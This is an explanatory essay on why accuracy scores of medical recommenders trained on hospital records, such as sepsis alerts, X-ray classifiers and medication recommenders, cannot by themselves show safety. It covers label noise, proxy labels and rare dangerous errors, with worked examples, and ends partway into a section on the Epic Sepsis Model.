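# Why performance metrics alone cannot establish the safety of a medical recommender trained on clinical records

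## What a medical recommender is and what its test scores measure

A medical recommender is software that suggests a diagnosis, test or treatment for an individual patient, whether or not a clinician makes the final decision. Developers build many of these systems with machine learning, in which a program processes thousands of past cases from hospital records and adjusts its settings until its answers match the recorded ones. They then test it on other cases from the same records and publish a score. A high score means that the software's answers match the records, but it does not establish that the software is safe to use on patients, because hospital records contain errors and software can score well by repeating them.

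*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces the written report on an image from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The patient had a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma and a new fever, and the doctors wanted to know whether it was pneumonia. The radiologist saw no sign of it. However, the dataset's labels came from a text-processing program that took phrases ruling pneumonia out as mentions of pneumonia, so the image was labeled as a pneumonia case. On a test that includes this image, a model scores higher by answering "pneumonia" than by agreeing with the radiologist.

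Rafferty and Rajan also had two radiologists check 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. This does not give an error rate for the whole collections, because the sample held equal numbers of common and rare findings and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about one image in five. The researchers' best model trained on MIMIC-CXR still scored 0.893 when tested against the automatic labels on unseen images from the same collection, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

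### The main kinds of recommender

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) points out that hospitals already make wide use of computer systems that give advice based on fixed rules, especially for safe prescribing. Experts write those rules and can read and change them. A machine learning system takes its behaviour from data, so a fault in the data can cause a fault in the advice without appearing in any rule that a person could inspect.

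The simplest learned recommenders classify patients or estimate a risk. An image classifier suggests a diagnosis from an X-ray or a photograph of a mole. A risk alert automatically analyzes routine measurements and warns staff when, for example, the estimated chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) passes a set level. Although an alert only makes a prediction, hospitals install it to prompt action.

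A treatment policy proposes an action at each stage of an illness. Researchers derive such policies from clinical records by reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total numerical reward. Challen and colleagues mention a policy for dosing the blood thinner heparin, where the reward was time in the therapeutic range, and one for controlling blood sugar in patients with sepsis, where the aim was to minimise deaths.

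Medication recommenders propose a whole prescription. One recent example is EviDrug, which Li, Pan and Qi (2026) present in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*. The model takes the diagnosis and procedure codes from a hospital stay, together with the patient's earlier prescriptions, and returns a set of drug classes. Both training and testing treat the drugs listed in the patient's record for that stay as the correct answer.

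Language models, the programs behind general-purpose chatbots, can attempt any of these jobs from ordinary text. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model that reviewed the records of 277 patients in British primary care for prescribing problems and suggested fixes.

### From records to a score

To produce a published score, developers usually start by pulling records from a hospital database and deciding which patients qualify. That decision affects the result. Li and colleagues, for example, kept only patients with at least two usable admissions, which excluded anyone who came to hospital only once.

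Next they define the label, the answer recorded for each case. Many teams use the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign to an admission. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared such codes with laboratory results for seven conditions. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, blood tests showed severe hyperkalaemia, a dangerous excess of potassium, in 810 of 59,298 admissions, but only 38 admissions carried the code. A dataset that relied on codes would label at least 772 of the severe cases as not having the condition. At a Stanford children's hospital with fewer than half as many admissions, 353 carried the code. The two hospitals differed far less in their blood test results than in their use of the code, so the label depended heavily on local coding habits.

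The developers then split the data at random. Most of it goes into a training set, a small part into a validation set for tuning, and the rest into a test set that they hold back until the end. Rafferty and Rajan divided their images 80/10/10, and Li and colleagues their patients roughly 72/8/20. Both teams kept each patient's data in only one set, so that a model could not score higher by recognising patients it was trained on. Finally, the developers run the model on the test set and report how well its answers match the labels.

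A random split guards against memorisation but not against faults in the records, because it spreads them evenly across the training and test sets. If 8% of a hospital's labels are wrong, about 8% will be wrong in each set, for the same reasons and in the same sorts of patient. Let *x* be what the software receives about a patient, *y* the truth and *ỹ* the label. Training and test cases are both draws of the pair (*x*, *ỹ*) from one distribution. The test score estimates how well the output *f*(*x*) agrees with *ỹ*, and its calculation does not use *y*.

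A model gains from this only to the extent that the errors follow some pattern in *x*, since it cannot predict random errors. The lymphoma patient's X-ray showed an implanted port of the kind doctors use to give chemotherapy. Patients with such ports may well have more X-rays to check for infection, and so more reports that mention pneumonia only to rule it out. If so, a model could learn to link the port with the pneumonia label, which would raise its score on the test set.

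When the label is a doctor's decision, its errors are likely to follow a pattern. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that models built on them can reproduce and even magnify mistakes of human judgment. Their study of testing for heart attack, *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), found that physicians overtested some patients and undertested others, partly because they gave too much weight to salient symptoms such as chest pain.

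Recorded prescriptions can also be wrong. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) audited 100 inpatient records and found problems at 37 of 500 checked points. A recommender that matched those prescriptions perfectly would repeat all 37 problems. *SafeDrug* (2021) reports that about 8% of the drug pairs patients received together in MIMIC-III, an older intensive-care dataset, are known to interact, and that a model built on those past combinations also recommended interacting pairs at a high rate. Doctors sometimes accept an interaction knowingly, so not every such pair is a mistake, but a score based on matching the record does not separate mistakes from deliberate choices.

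Errors in test labels can also lower a model's score. MedCalc-Bench tests how well language models work out standard medical risk scores from a patient's notes, and an earlier language model helped to produce its answer labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or had no computable answer. Grading against these labels understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points, because those models did not make the same mistakes. Training on the original labels also made a small model less accurate. On 50 cases that physicians had worked out themselves, it scored 13.5 points lower than a copy trained on corrected labels.

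### What the numbers mean

A made-up example illustrates the common scores. A sepsis alert sorts 1,000 patients into three groups by predicted risk, and the labels show who had sepsis.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Labelled sepsis | Labelled no sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2.5% | 800 | 20 | 780 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

If the hospital sets the alert to fire for the top two groups, it flags 80 of the 100 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 80%. It doesn't flag 780 of the 900 other patients, so its specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, is about 87%. Raising the threshold so that the alert fires only for the top group lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to about 96%.

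AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, with ties counting as half. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The sepsis patient has the higher predicted risk in 67,200 of them and the same risk in 19,600, so the AUROC is (67,200 + 9,800) / 90,000, or about 0.86.

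Average precision is based on precision, the share of flagged patients who really are cases. Precision is 60% if the alert fires for the top group, 40% if it fires for the top two, and 10% if it fires for everyone. Average precision weights each figure by the share of all cases newly caught at that step and adds the results, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46. Random guessing would score about 0.10, the share of cases in the ward. That baseline rises with the number of positive labels, which may be why adding false positives to a test set raised average precision in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, a study of diabetes in pregnancy.

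Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. The alert in the table is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 60% had sepsis, and the predictions for the lower-risk groups match in the same way. If the alert had shown 90% for the top group, its ranking of patients and all its other scores would be the same, but a doctor who believed the number would badly overestimate the risk of sepsis.

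Medication recommenders are scored on whole lists of drugs, often with the Jaccard index, which is the number of drugs on both the recommended and the recorded list divided by the number on at least one of them. If the record has four drugs and the software recommends three of them plus one other, the index is 3/5, or 0.6. It is still 0.6 if the fourth recorded drug was a mistake and the software's substitute was the right choice, and copying the mistake would have scored 1. On the largest of its three datasets, EviDrug scored 0.50, ahead of twelve earlier methods. *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) describes predictive accuracy in this field as "matching historically prescribed regimens" and measures dangerous drug combinations separately.

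Some developers also test a recommender against a standard that doesn't come from the clinical records. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) checks a recommender against the Beers criteria, a published list of drugs that older people should generally avoid, and reports 61% fewer violations than an older model. This is better evidence about prescribing quality than overlap with past prescriptions, but the test still only counts rule violations in recommendations, and no patient takes the drugs.

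A test's name doesn't establish what it measures. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) gave language models the relevant formula along with each question, and accuracy rose from about 52% to between 81% and 85%. He concluded that the benchmark mostly tests formula recall and arithmetic, though a reader might assume it tests clinical reasoning.

### Performance and safety

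All of these scores measure how closely software agrees with a set of answers. Safety also depends on how and where the software is used. A recommender is safe for a stated use in a stated setting if the risk of harm to patients there is acceptable, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of each harm. The same X-ray classifier might be safe as a second check behind a radiologist and unsafe in a clinic that has no radiologist, even though its reported AUROC is the same in both cases.

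The alert in the table misses 20 sepsis patients. Even if every label is correct, sensitivity counts these misses equally, whether a nurse would have noticed the sepsis within minutes or the patient would have died overnight. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a skin-lesion classifier that was more accurate than clinicians across all test cases but missed more of the malignant ones. The clinicians had been more cautious where a miss could be fatal, which lowered their overall accuracy.

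The same system can score very differently depending on how much of its job the score covers. The language model in the NHS study flagged all 206 patients who had a significant prescribing problem, a sensitivity of 100%. It correctly identified every problem in 121 of them, and also proposed a fully correct intervention in only 71, about a third of the 206.

Test scores also leave out what clinicians do with the advice. Challen and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms swayed the doctors who saw them. The errors of software and clinician are therefore not independent, and a test of the software alone cannot show how often the two together will go wrong. The scores also leave out patient outcomes, such as death, complications or recovery. A correct alert that arrives too late to change treatment improves the score without helping the patient.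 Challen and colleagues describe a worse hypothetical case in which a system predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, doctors give them palliative instead of curative treatment, and the resulting deaths confirm the prediction.

Performance scores are necessary evidence for the safety of a medical recommender, but no score on clinical records, however high, is sufficient to establish it. A hospital that does not know how often an alert misses sepsis cannot estimate the harm, and a poor result against carefully checked labels is reason enough to keep a system away from patients. A good result does not show whether the labels were right, how bad the remaining errors are or what happens once clinicians act on the advice. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use, therefore needs other evidence on these points.

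## How wrong labels distort a test score

Label noise is disagreement between a dataset's labels and the truth about the patients. It can make a test score too high or too low, depending on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that a model can learn.

### Where wrong labels come from

Some errors begin with coding, as in the Toronto admissions where blood tests showed severe hyperkalaemia but staff seldom entered the code. Others begin with data entry. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Coombe, a maternity hospital in Dublin, records gestational diabetes. Staff choose "diabetes developed during pregnancy" from a drop-down list, the only coded place for the diagnosis in the record system. If nobody returns to the list after a positive test, the record shows a pregnancy without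 diabetes.

Software that extracts labels from text adds its own mistakes. The lymphoma patient's X-ray got its pneumonia label this way. In MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical risk scores, Ye and colleagues found a label based on a physiologically impossible level of albumin, a blood protein. The language model that extracted the values had probably taken the haemoglobin result instead.

Experts also disagree with each other. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) reports that two dermatologists looking at the same case agreed on the most likely diagnosis 58% of the time. Examining tissue in a laboratory does not always resolve the disagreement. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which the specialists who examined the tissue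 agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Whether a model can learn the errors depends on how they arise. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. That chance may be the same for everyone, as with a rapid test that has a fixed failure rate, or it may vary with the true diagnosis, the patient's demographic group, or the details of the individual case. Errors that depend on a patient's details are the easiest to learn, because the model receives many of those details as input.

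Krohn-Grimberghe found an example of a predictable error when he checked the programs that compute MedCalc-Bench's answers. One of them calculates the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a measure of how much chronic illness a patient has. Because "liver disease" was misspelled in the code, the program gave patients no points for having it. Those labels are all wrong in the same way, so a model that learned to ignore liver disease would score higher on this part of the test than one that applied the published index.

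### The arithmetic of a noisy test

The effect of random errors is easy to calculate. Assume that the model's errors and the label errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Among women who have gestational diabetes, for example, the model is then no more likely to miss those whom the record also missed. Let *π* be the share of patients who have the condition, *a* the sensitivity of the labels and *b* their specificity. Among patients with a positive label, the share who really have the condition is

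*q* = *πa* / [*πa* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *b*)]

and among patients with a negative label, the share who really do not have it is

*r* = (1 − *π*)*b* / [(1 − *π*)*b* + *π*(1 − *a*)].

A model with true sensitivity *Se* and true specificity *Sp* flags a share *Se* of the real cases among the positive labels, and a share 1 − *Sp* of the patients who are there by mistake. The same reasoning holds for the negative labels, so

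apparent sensitivity = *q* × *Se* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *Sp*)

apparent specificity = *r* × *Sp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *Se*).

The Dublin hospital provides realistic values. Its diabetes team kept a separate list of confirmed cases, which put the prevalence of gestational diabetes at 10.5%. Compared with that list, the hospital record had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 97.7%. In 10,000 pregnancies, these rates give the following counts.

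| | Record shows diabetes | Record shows no diabetes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has gestational diabetes | 900 | 150 | 1,050 |
| Does not have it | 206 | 8,744 | 8,950 |
| Total | 1,106 | 8,894 | 10,000 |

A model whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90% would flag 810 of the 900 real cases in the first column and, by mistake, about 21 of the 206 women there without diabetes. Its apparent sensitivity would be 831 out of 1,106, or 75%, and its apparent specificity would be about 89%. Most of the lost sensitivity comes from errors in the record, since about 185 of the model's 275 apparent misses are women without diabetes whom it correctly did not flag.

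| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on both measures | 90% | 90% | 75% | 89% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 81% | 98% |
| Copies the recording errors | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The model in the last row misses one in seven women with diabetes and still gets a perfect score. The formulas do not apply to it because its errors are the same as the label errors, but the score can be calculated directly from the counts. No real model could copy every label error, because some are random. But a model that copies a few will score higher than an equally accurate model that copies none, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring model may pick the worse one.

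The distortion grows as the condition becomes rarer. If only 1% of the women had diabetes and the record were as reliable as before, *q* would fall to 0.27, because false entries among the many healthy women would outnumber the real cases. A perfect model would then appear to have a sensitivity of 27%. Under the same assumptions, label errors also move AUROC towards 0.5, multiplying its distance from 0.5 by *q* + *r* − 1, which is about 0.80 for the table above.

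A developer who has measured *π*, *a* and *b* in an audit can solve the equations for the true sensitivity and specificity, but the results are correct only if the errors are independent. For the copying model, the correction gives a sensitivity of 123%, which is impossible, so the developer can tell that something is wrong. If a model had learned only some of the errors, the correction could give a believable figure that is too high.

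### Recording errors in a real test

Germaine and colleagues matched 37,651 of the Dublin hospital's pregnancy records from 2018 to 2022 against the diabetes team's list to test how much the recording errors mattered. The team updated the list each day as the laboratory confirmed new cases. The records and the list agreed on 3,388 women with diabetes and 32,928 without. The records omitted diabetes for 564 women on the list and showed it for 771 who were not on it.

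The researchers then trained models to predict gestational diabetes from 79 items of information available at the first hospital visit, usually around the twelfth week. They left out 2020, when the pandemic disrupted screening. They trained one model on the raw labels from the hospital record and another on the "validated" labels, then tested both on validated labels. The results were almost identical: both models had an AUROC of 0.817, and average precision was 0.451 for the model trained on raw labels and 0.450 for the other. Three other types of model showed equally small differences.

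Errors in the test labels had a larger effect. When the researchers tested the model trained on validated labels against the hospital record's labels, its AUROC was 0.814, but its average precision fell from 0.450 to 0.395. A reader who saw only the 0.395 would underestimate the model's average precision by about an eighth.

This comparison is limited because the validated dataset kept only pregnancies on which the two sources agreed, leaving out the 3.5% that were disputed across the five years. The remaining pregnancies have the same labels in both datasets, so the fall in average precision must come from the disputed ones, which only the raw test included. The study shows that a few disputed cases can shift a score noticeably, but it does not show how well the model did on those women, some of whom may have been the hardest to diagnose.

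Random errors at the rates for the years in the study should have lowered the AUROC from 0.817 to about 0.76, according to the formula above, but it fell only to 0.814. The women whom only the hospital record listed as diabetic probably had high predicted risks, much like the confirmed cases. The published figures fit two possible explanations. Staff may have been more likely to pick the diabetes entry for women who were heavier or had had the condition before, in which case the errors followed a pattern that a model could learn. Or some of these women may have had diabetes but been missing from the team's list, which the researchers accept is possible.

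The researchers also randomly flipped up to 90% of the validated labels. Errors in the training set lowered performance gradually. In the test set, false-positive labels lowered AUROC more than false-negative ones, as expected for a condition that affects about one woman in ten. The researchers caution that real recording errors may not behave like these simulated ones.

Label quality also changed from year to year. Of the women the record listed as diabetic, 70% were on the team's list in 2020 and 89% in 2021. A perfect model's apparent sensitivity would equal this share, so it would have risen by 19 percentage points in a year without any change to the software.

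### Answer keys written by software

MedCalc-Bench used software to produce both its training labels and its test labels. One language model matched patient notes with suitable risk scores, and a stronger one, GPT-4, extracted the relevant values from each note. Scripts then calculated the answers.

Ye and colleagues checked the 1,047 test labels in three stages. In the first, they gave each label and its derivation to a newer language model with web search, ran the check five times, and marked the label as a likely error if it failed at least four times. This flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%. In the second, the newer model calculated each answer without seeing the original, and they kept the result if enough of five runs agreed. This gave a firm result for 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the model found that the answer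 could not be calculated from the note. One of those 66 questions applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. The two groups together make up 27.3% of the test, and the true figure may be higher, because the 160 cases without a firm result were probably the difficult ones.

In the last stage, three physicians worked out 50 of the disputed answers themselves. They agreed with the new labels in 37 cases and with the original labels in 10. The researchers chose these cases from the ones where the two sets of labels differed most, so the 20% agreement with the originals does not apply to the whole benchmark.

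If 27% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model can score only about 73%. Krohn-Grimberghe lists a published system, trained on the benchmark's original training labels, that scored 74% on the original test. The difference is too small to prove anything, but one would expect a score at or above a perfect model's if the system had learned some of the errors. The same scripts produced the answers in the training and test sets, so a system could learn any fault in a script from the training labels.

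The training experiment by Ye and colleagues, which compared two copies of a small model, supports this reading. Both copies began with 28% accuracy on the physicians' 50 cases. Training raised this to 38% with the original labels and 52% with the recalculated ones. On the 887 recalculated test cases, which include many where the two sets of labels agree, the scores were closer, 63% and 71% respectively. In Dublin, correcting the training labels made no visible difference, but the MedCalc-Bench errors were far more common than those in Dublin, and many followed fixed rules.

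Label errors also make up a growing share of a model's apparent mistakes as the model improves. Krohn-Grimberghe tested language models on a later version of the benchmark, in which its creators had already corrected some labels. He gave the 198 questions that a mid-range model had failed to a much stronger one, which answered 140 of them correctly. He attributed 19 of the 58 remaining failures, about a third, to faulty answers or grading and 29 to the model, and could not decide about the other 10.

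### Cases without an agreed answer

For many patients, even a careful check cannot establish the truth, because experts who study the same evidence reach different conclusions. The usual practice is to take a vote and treat the winning conclusion as the truth.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, examined this practice on skin photographs covering 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the possible diagnoses for each case. The researchers distinguish two reasons for disagreement. Dermatologists make mistakes, which better training or more dermatologists per case can reduce. A photograph also sometimes doesn't contain enough information to decide, however many dermatologists examine it.

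In one of their examples, two of six readers ranked haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, as the most likely diagnosis. Another gave melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as the only diagnosis, and a fourth mentioned neither. If haemangioma wins the vote, a classifier that lists it among its three suggestions counts as correct, whether or not it also lists melanoma. If the patient does have melanoma, its presence on that list could determine whether anyone does a biopsy.

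Stutz and colleagues replaced the single vote with 1,000 plausible versions of the truth for each case, which they generated with statistical models. The versions vary more when the dermatologists disagree more, or when the researchers assume they are less reliable. At a medium level of assumed reliability, the leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier's measured accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable versions. The ranking of the four classifiers changed when the researchers also scored them on the second and third most likely diagnoses. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty on average, but many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level.

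Voting also affects the safety margins that developers build into a model. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), which uses the same photographs, studies models that return a set of possible diagnoses large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Stutz et al. set the rate at 72% using the voted labels. When they checked the sets against the full range of the experts' opinions, the sets fell short of that rate by 10% on average. A clinic that relied on the stated rate would miss plausible diagnoses more often than it expected.

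Disagreement among the experts who label a test can also make a weak model look as good as an expert. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*. Suppose three of five radiologists report a finding on an X-ray. Another radiologist with the same training has about a 60% chance of matching the majority, and a coin flip has a 50% chance. On a test of such cases, an expert scores about 60% and is hard to tell apart from someone who guesses. If nine in ten experts agree on every case instead, the expert scores about 90% and the guesser still scores 50%.

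One study used 500 chest X-rays from Stanford, each labelled by five radiologists, to compare AI models with three other radiologists. For an enlarged heart, the three radiologists and a leading model had nearly the same overall F1 scores, 0.68 and 0.66. (F1 combines sensitivity and precision and has a maximum of 1.) On the images where all five labellers agreed, the model scored 0.35 lower than the radiologists. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous images, more than 0.22 ahead of two leading models. On the images where only three of the five labellers agreed, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models scored slightly higher. An average over all the images would hide the models' failures on the clear cases, where mistakes are hardest to excuse.

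Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for each level of agreement. Lionetti and colleagues propose keeping a single score but replacing the yes-or-no label with the share of experts who reported the finding, so that a vote of six to four counts for less than a unanimous one. On several skin and chest X-ray tasks, this changed which model scored highest. Both methods need separate answers from several experts, but most hospital records contain only one.

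### Why rare dangerous errors disappear

The label errors discussed so far shift scores by a few points or a few tens of points, but the errors that matter most for safety may be too rare to move a score at all. If a recommender suggests a tenfold overdose in a small share *p* of cases, the chance that a test of *n* independent cases contains no such suggestion is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test with no dangerous errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that their rate is below about 3 in *n*.

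To show that the rate of dangerous errors is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 cases without one. Most medical test sets are much smaller. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* used 1,949 test cases, which could at best show a rate below about 1 in 650. The test set must be larger still when the error can only happen to some patients. To show that a model misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 women with gestational diabetes, a developer needs 30,000 women with the condition, or about 286,000 pregnancies at the Dublin prevalence.

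These figures hold only if the labels are correct. If 2% of the 30,000 cases are labelled wrongly, even a perfect model will appear to make about 600 mistakes. A model that makes dangerous errors at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 adds about three. The number of wrong labels would vary by about 24 either way from one such test set to another, so no one could detect the three dangerous errors from the total. The developer cannot report zero dangerous errors unless someone checks by hand all of the roughly 600 disagreements between the model and the labels.

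Reviewing the cases where the model and the label disagree finds only the errors that cause a disagreement. Random label errors can add hundreds of harmless disagreements, but a careful reviewer could still find a dangerous error among them. If the model learned an overdose from the records, perhaps because a clinic entered a drug's strength in the wrong unit, its recommendation will match a label with the same mistake, so the case will count as a success and won't be reviewed.

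### Can a model be better than its labels?

One objection to all this is that models average out noise. A model learns from thousands of cases, random errors in different directions cancel, and the result may be more accurate than the labels it learned from. The objection is correct for one kind of error. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true diagnosis, the chance that a patient with details *x* has a positive label is

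P(*ỹ* = 1 | *x*) = (1 − *b*) + (*a* + *b* − 1) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*).

With the Dublin figures, the labelled risk is 0.023 + 0.834 times the true risk. It rises steadily with the true risk, so a model that learns it well still ranks patients in the right order. Only the calibration is wrong, so a woman with a true risk of 60% gets a prediction of about 52%. This may help explain why correcting the training labels in Dublin made so little difference.

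The MedCalc-Bench experiment also gives the objection some support. The original labels matched the physicians on only 20% of the 50 disputed cases, yet training on labels of that kind raised the model's match rate from 28% to 38%. Some of that gain may have come from learning the required answer format.

Averaging does not remove errors that depend on the patient's details. If a program drops the liver points for every patient with liver disease, the model only learns the mistake more reliably from more data. Averaging does not fix the test either. A model that is more accurate than its labels is marked wrong each time it corrects one, as the perfect model in the table is, and its developer cannot tell these corrections from real mistakes.

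Developers can also use noise-robust training, which adjusts the learning procedure for an assumed rate of label errors. Nagaraj and colleagues tested one such method on five clinical datasets of 3,456 to 62,916 patients each. They treated the original labels as the truth, changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative, and compared the method with ordinary training. When they changed 40% of the positive labels in a dataset for predicting death, the error rate was 33.2% with ordinary training and 19.4% with the noise-robust method.

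The researchers also asked how often a developer checking an individual case would be misled about whether the model was right, which they call regret. It happens when a prediction matches a wrong label and so looks correct, or when a correct prediction looks like a mistake. On the same dataset, regret affected 19.5% of cases with either method. The researchers prove that its expected rate equals the rate of wrong labels, whatever the model does. Noise-robust training did change the balance between the two types. In a lung cancer dataset, again with 40% of the positive labels changed, it reduced the share of cases where a wrong prediction looked correct from 23.4% to 11.3%. That is the more dangerous type, so the method is useful, but it doesn't identify the patients concerned.

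When only 5% of the positive labels were changed to negative, more than half of the cases in every dataset could have been mislabeled, because about half the patients had the condition and any negative label might have been one of the changed ones. Very few had been changed, and for most patients the chance of an error was small. But a low average error rate is only limited reassurance to a doctor who wants to know whether a particular patient's label is right.

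Nagaraj and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. They generate many plausible corrected versions of the dataset, train a model on each, and withhold recommendations for cases the models often get wrong. When 20% of the positive labels in an intensive-care dataset were wrong, withholding the 40% of predictions this method rated most doubtful reduced prediction errors more than withholding predictions based on the model's own confidence. The method depends on a correct estimate of how the label errors arise, which a hospital usually cannot get without checking some labels against a better source.

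### What expert relabelling fixes

The direct remedy is to have experts relabel the test set. This removes most mistakes in coding, data entry and text extraction, because the experts read the chart or X-ray themselves. Relabelling MedCalc-Bench changed both the scores of leading models and the behaviour of a model trained on the new labels. For a fair score, relabelling the test set matters more than relabelling the training set, and it is less work.

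Using a panel instead of a single reader reduces disagreement but does not remove it. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, two panels of three dermatologists agreed on the leading diagnosis 71% of the time, compared with 58% for two individuals. A different panel would therefore still have given another answer in more than a quarter of cases. The MedCalc-Bench review had only one physician for each case, so it could not measure how often a second physician would have disagreed.

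The choice of cases to relabel also affects the score. A fair review covers the cases where the model and the label disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements saves expensive expert time, but it finds only the label errors that lowered the model's score and none of those that raised it. Corrections can then raise the score but never lower it. The copying model from the Dublin arithmetic would keep its 100% because it would have no disagreements to review.

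Ye and colleagues sent physicians the cases where the old and new labels differed most. This made good use of the physicians' time, but it would similarly have missed errors that both sets of labels shared. Their five runs also used the same language model, so all five could misread a scoring rule in the same way and the vote would not correct the error.

Relabelling is also impractical for the very large tests that rare errors require. Fifty cases without a dangerous error show only that the rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below about 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without one. If three experts relabelled each case, they would have to do 90,000 readings, and their own error rate would have to be far below 1 in 10,000 for the labels to support the claim. For rare errors, a careful search for specific dangers, such as every recommendation above a drug's maximum dose, is likely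 to find more than a general comparison with labels.

Experts can only correct a label against the question it was meant to answer, so their review will not fix a badly chosen question. If a dataset uses the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient is, a reviewer can confirm that every cost is accurate and the model will still learn to predict cost rather than illness.

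## When the record stands in for something else

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, as when developers use the cost of a patient's care to measure illness. They use such labels because hospitals record what care costs but rarely record how ill a patient is as a single number.

In the earlier notation, the label *ỹ* correctly records some quantity *z*, but the hospital cares about *y*. A larger test set only measures the model's agreement with *z* more precisely. The harm depends on whether the gap between *z* and *y* differs from patient to patient. If equally ill patients always cost the same, ranking patients by cost would also rank them by illness, but in practice equally ill patients often differ in cost.

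### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such algorithm, typical of an approach that affects millions of patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs without using race as an input. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra help.

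The researchers compared the scores with the actual health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Unequal access to care meant that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, and this lower spending made Black patients appear healthier than they were.

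A model that uses cost as a stand-in for medical need can predict cost perfectly and still put some patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in one group, but only $1,600 on patients in a second group because they find it harder to get appointments. A care programme admits anyone whose predicted annual cost is above $7,900. Patients in the first group qualify with four conditions, while those in the second need five. The model's error is zero in both groups, so even testing each group separately would not reveal the problem.

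Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's developer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost. Under the original algorithm, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this excess by 84%.

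The new label is a better proxy for illness, but it is still imperfect because a chronic condition enters the record only after a clinician has diagnosed it. Patients who seldom see a doctor will have fewer recorded conditions than they really have. The choice of label also depends on the model's purpose. An insurer forecasting its budget should predict cost, and the same model would suit that job.

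### A sepsis label that depended on doctors

Sepsis has no single definitive test, so anyone who builds a sepsis alert has to decide which patients count as cases and when their sepsis began. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model combined information from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert.

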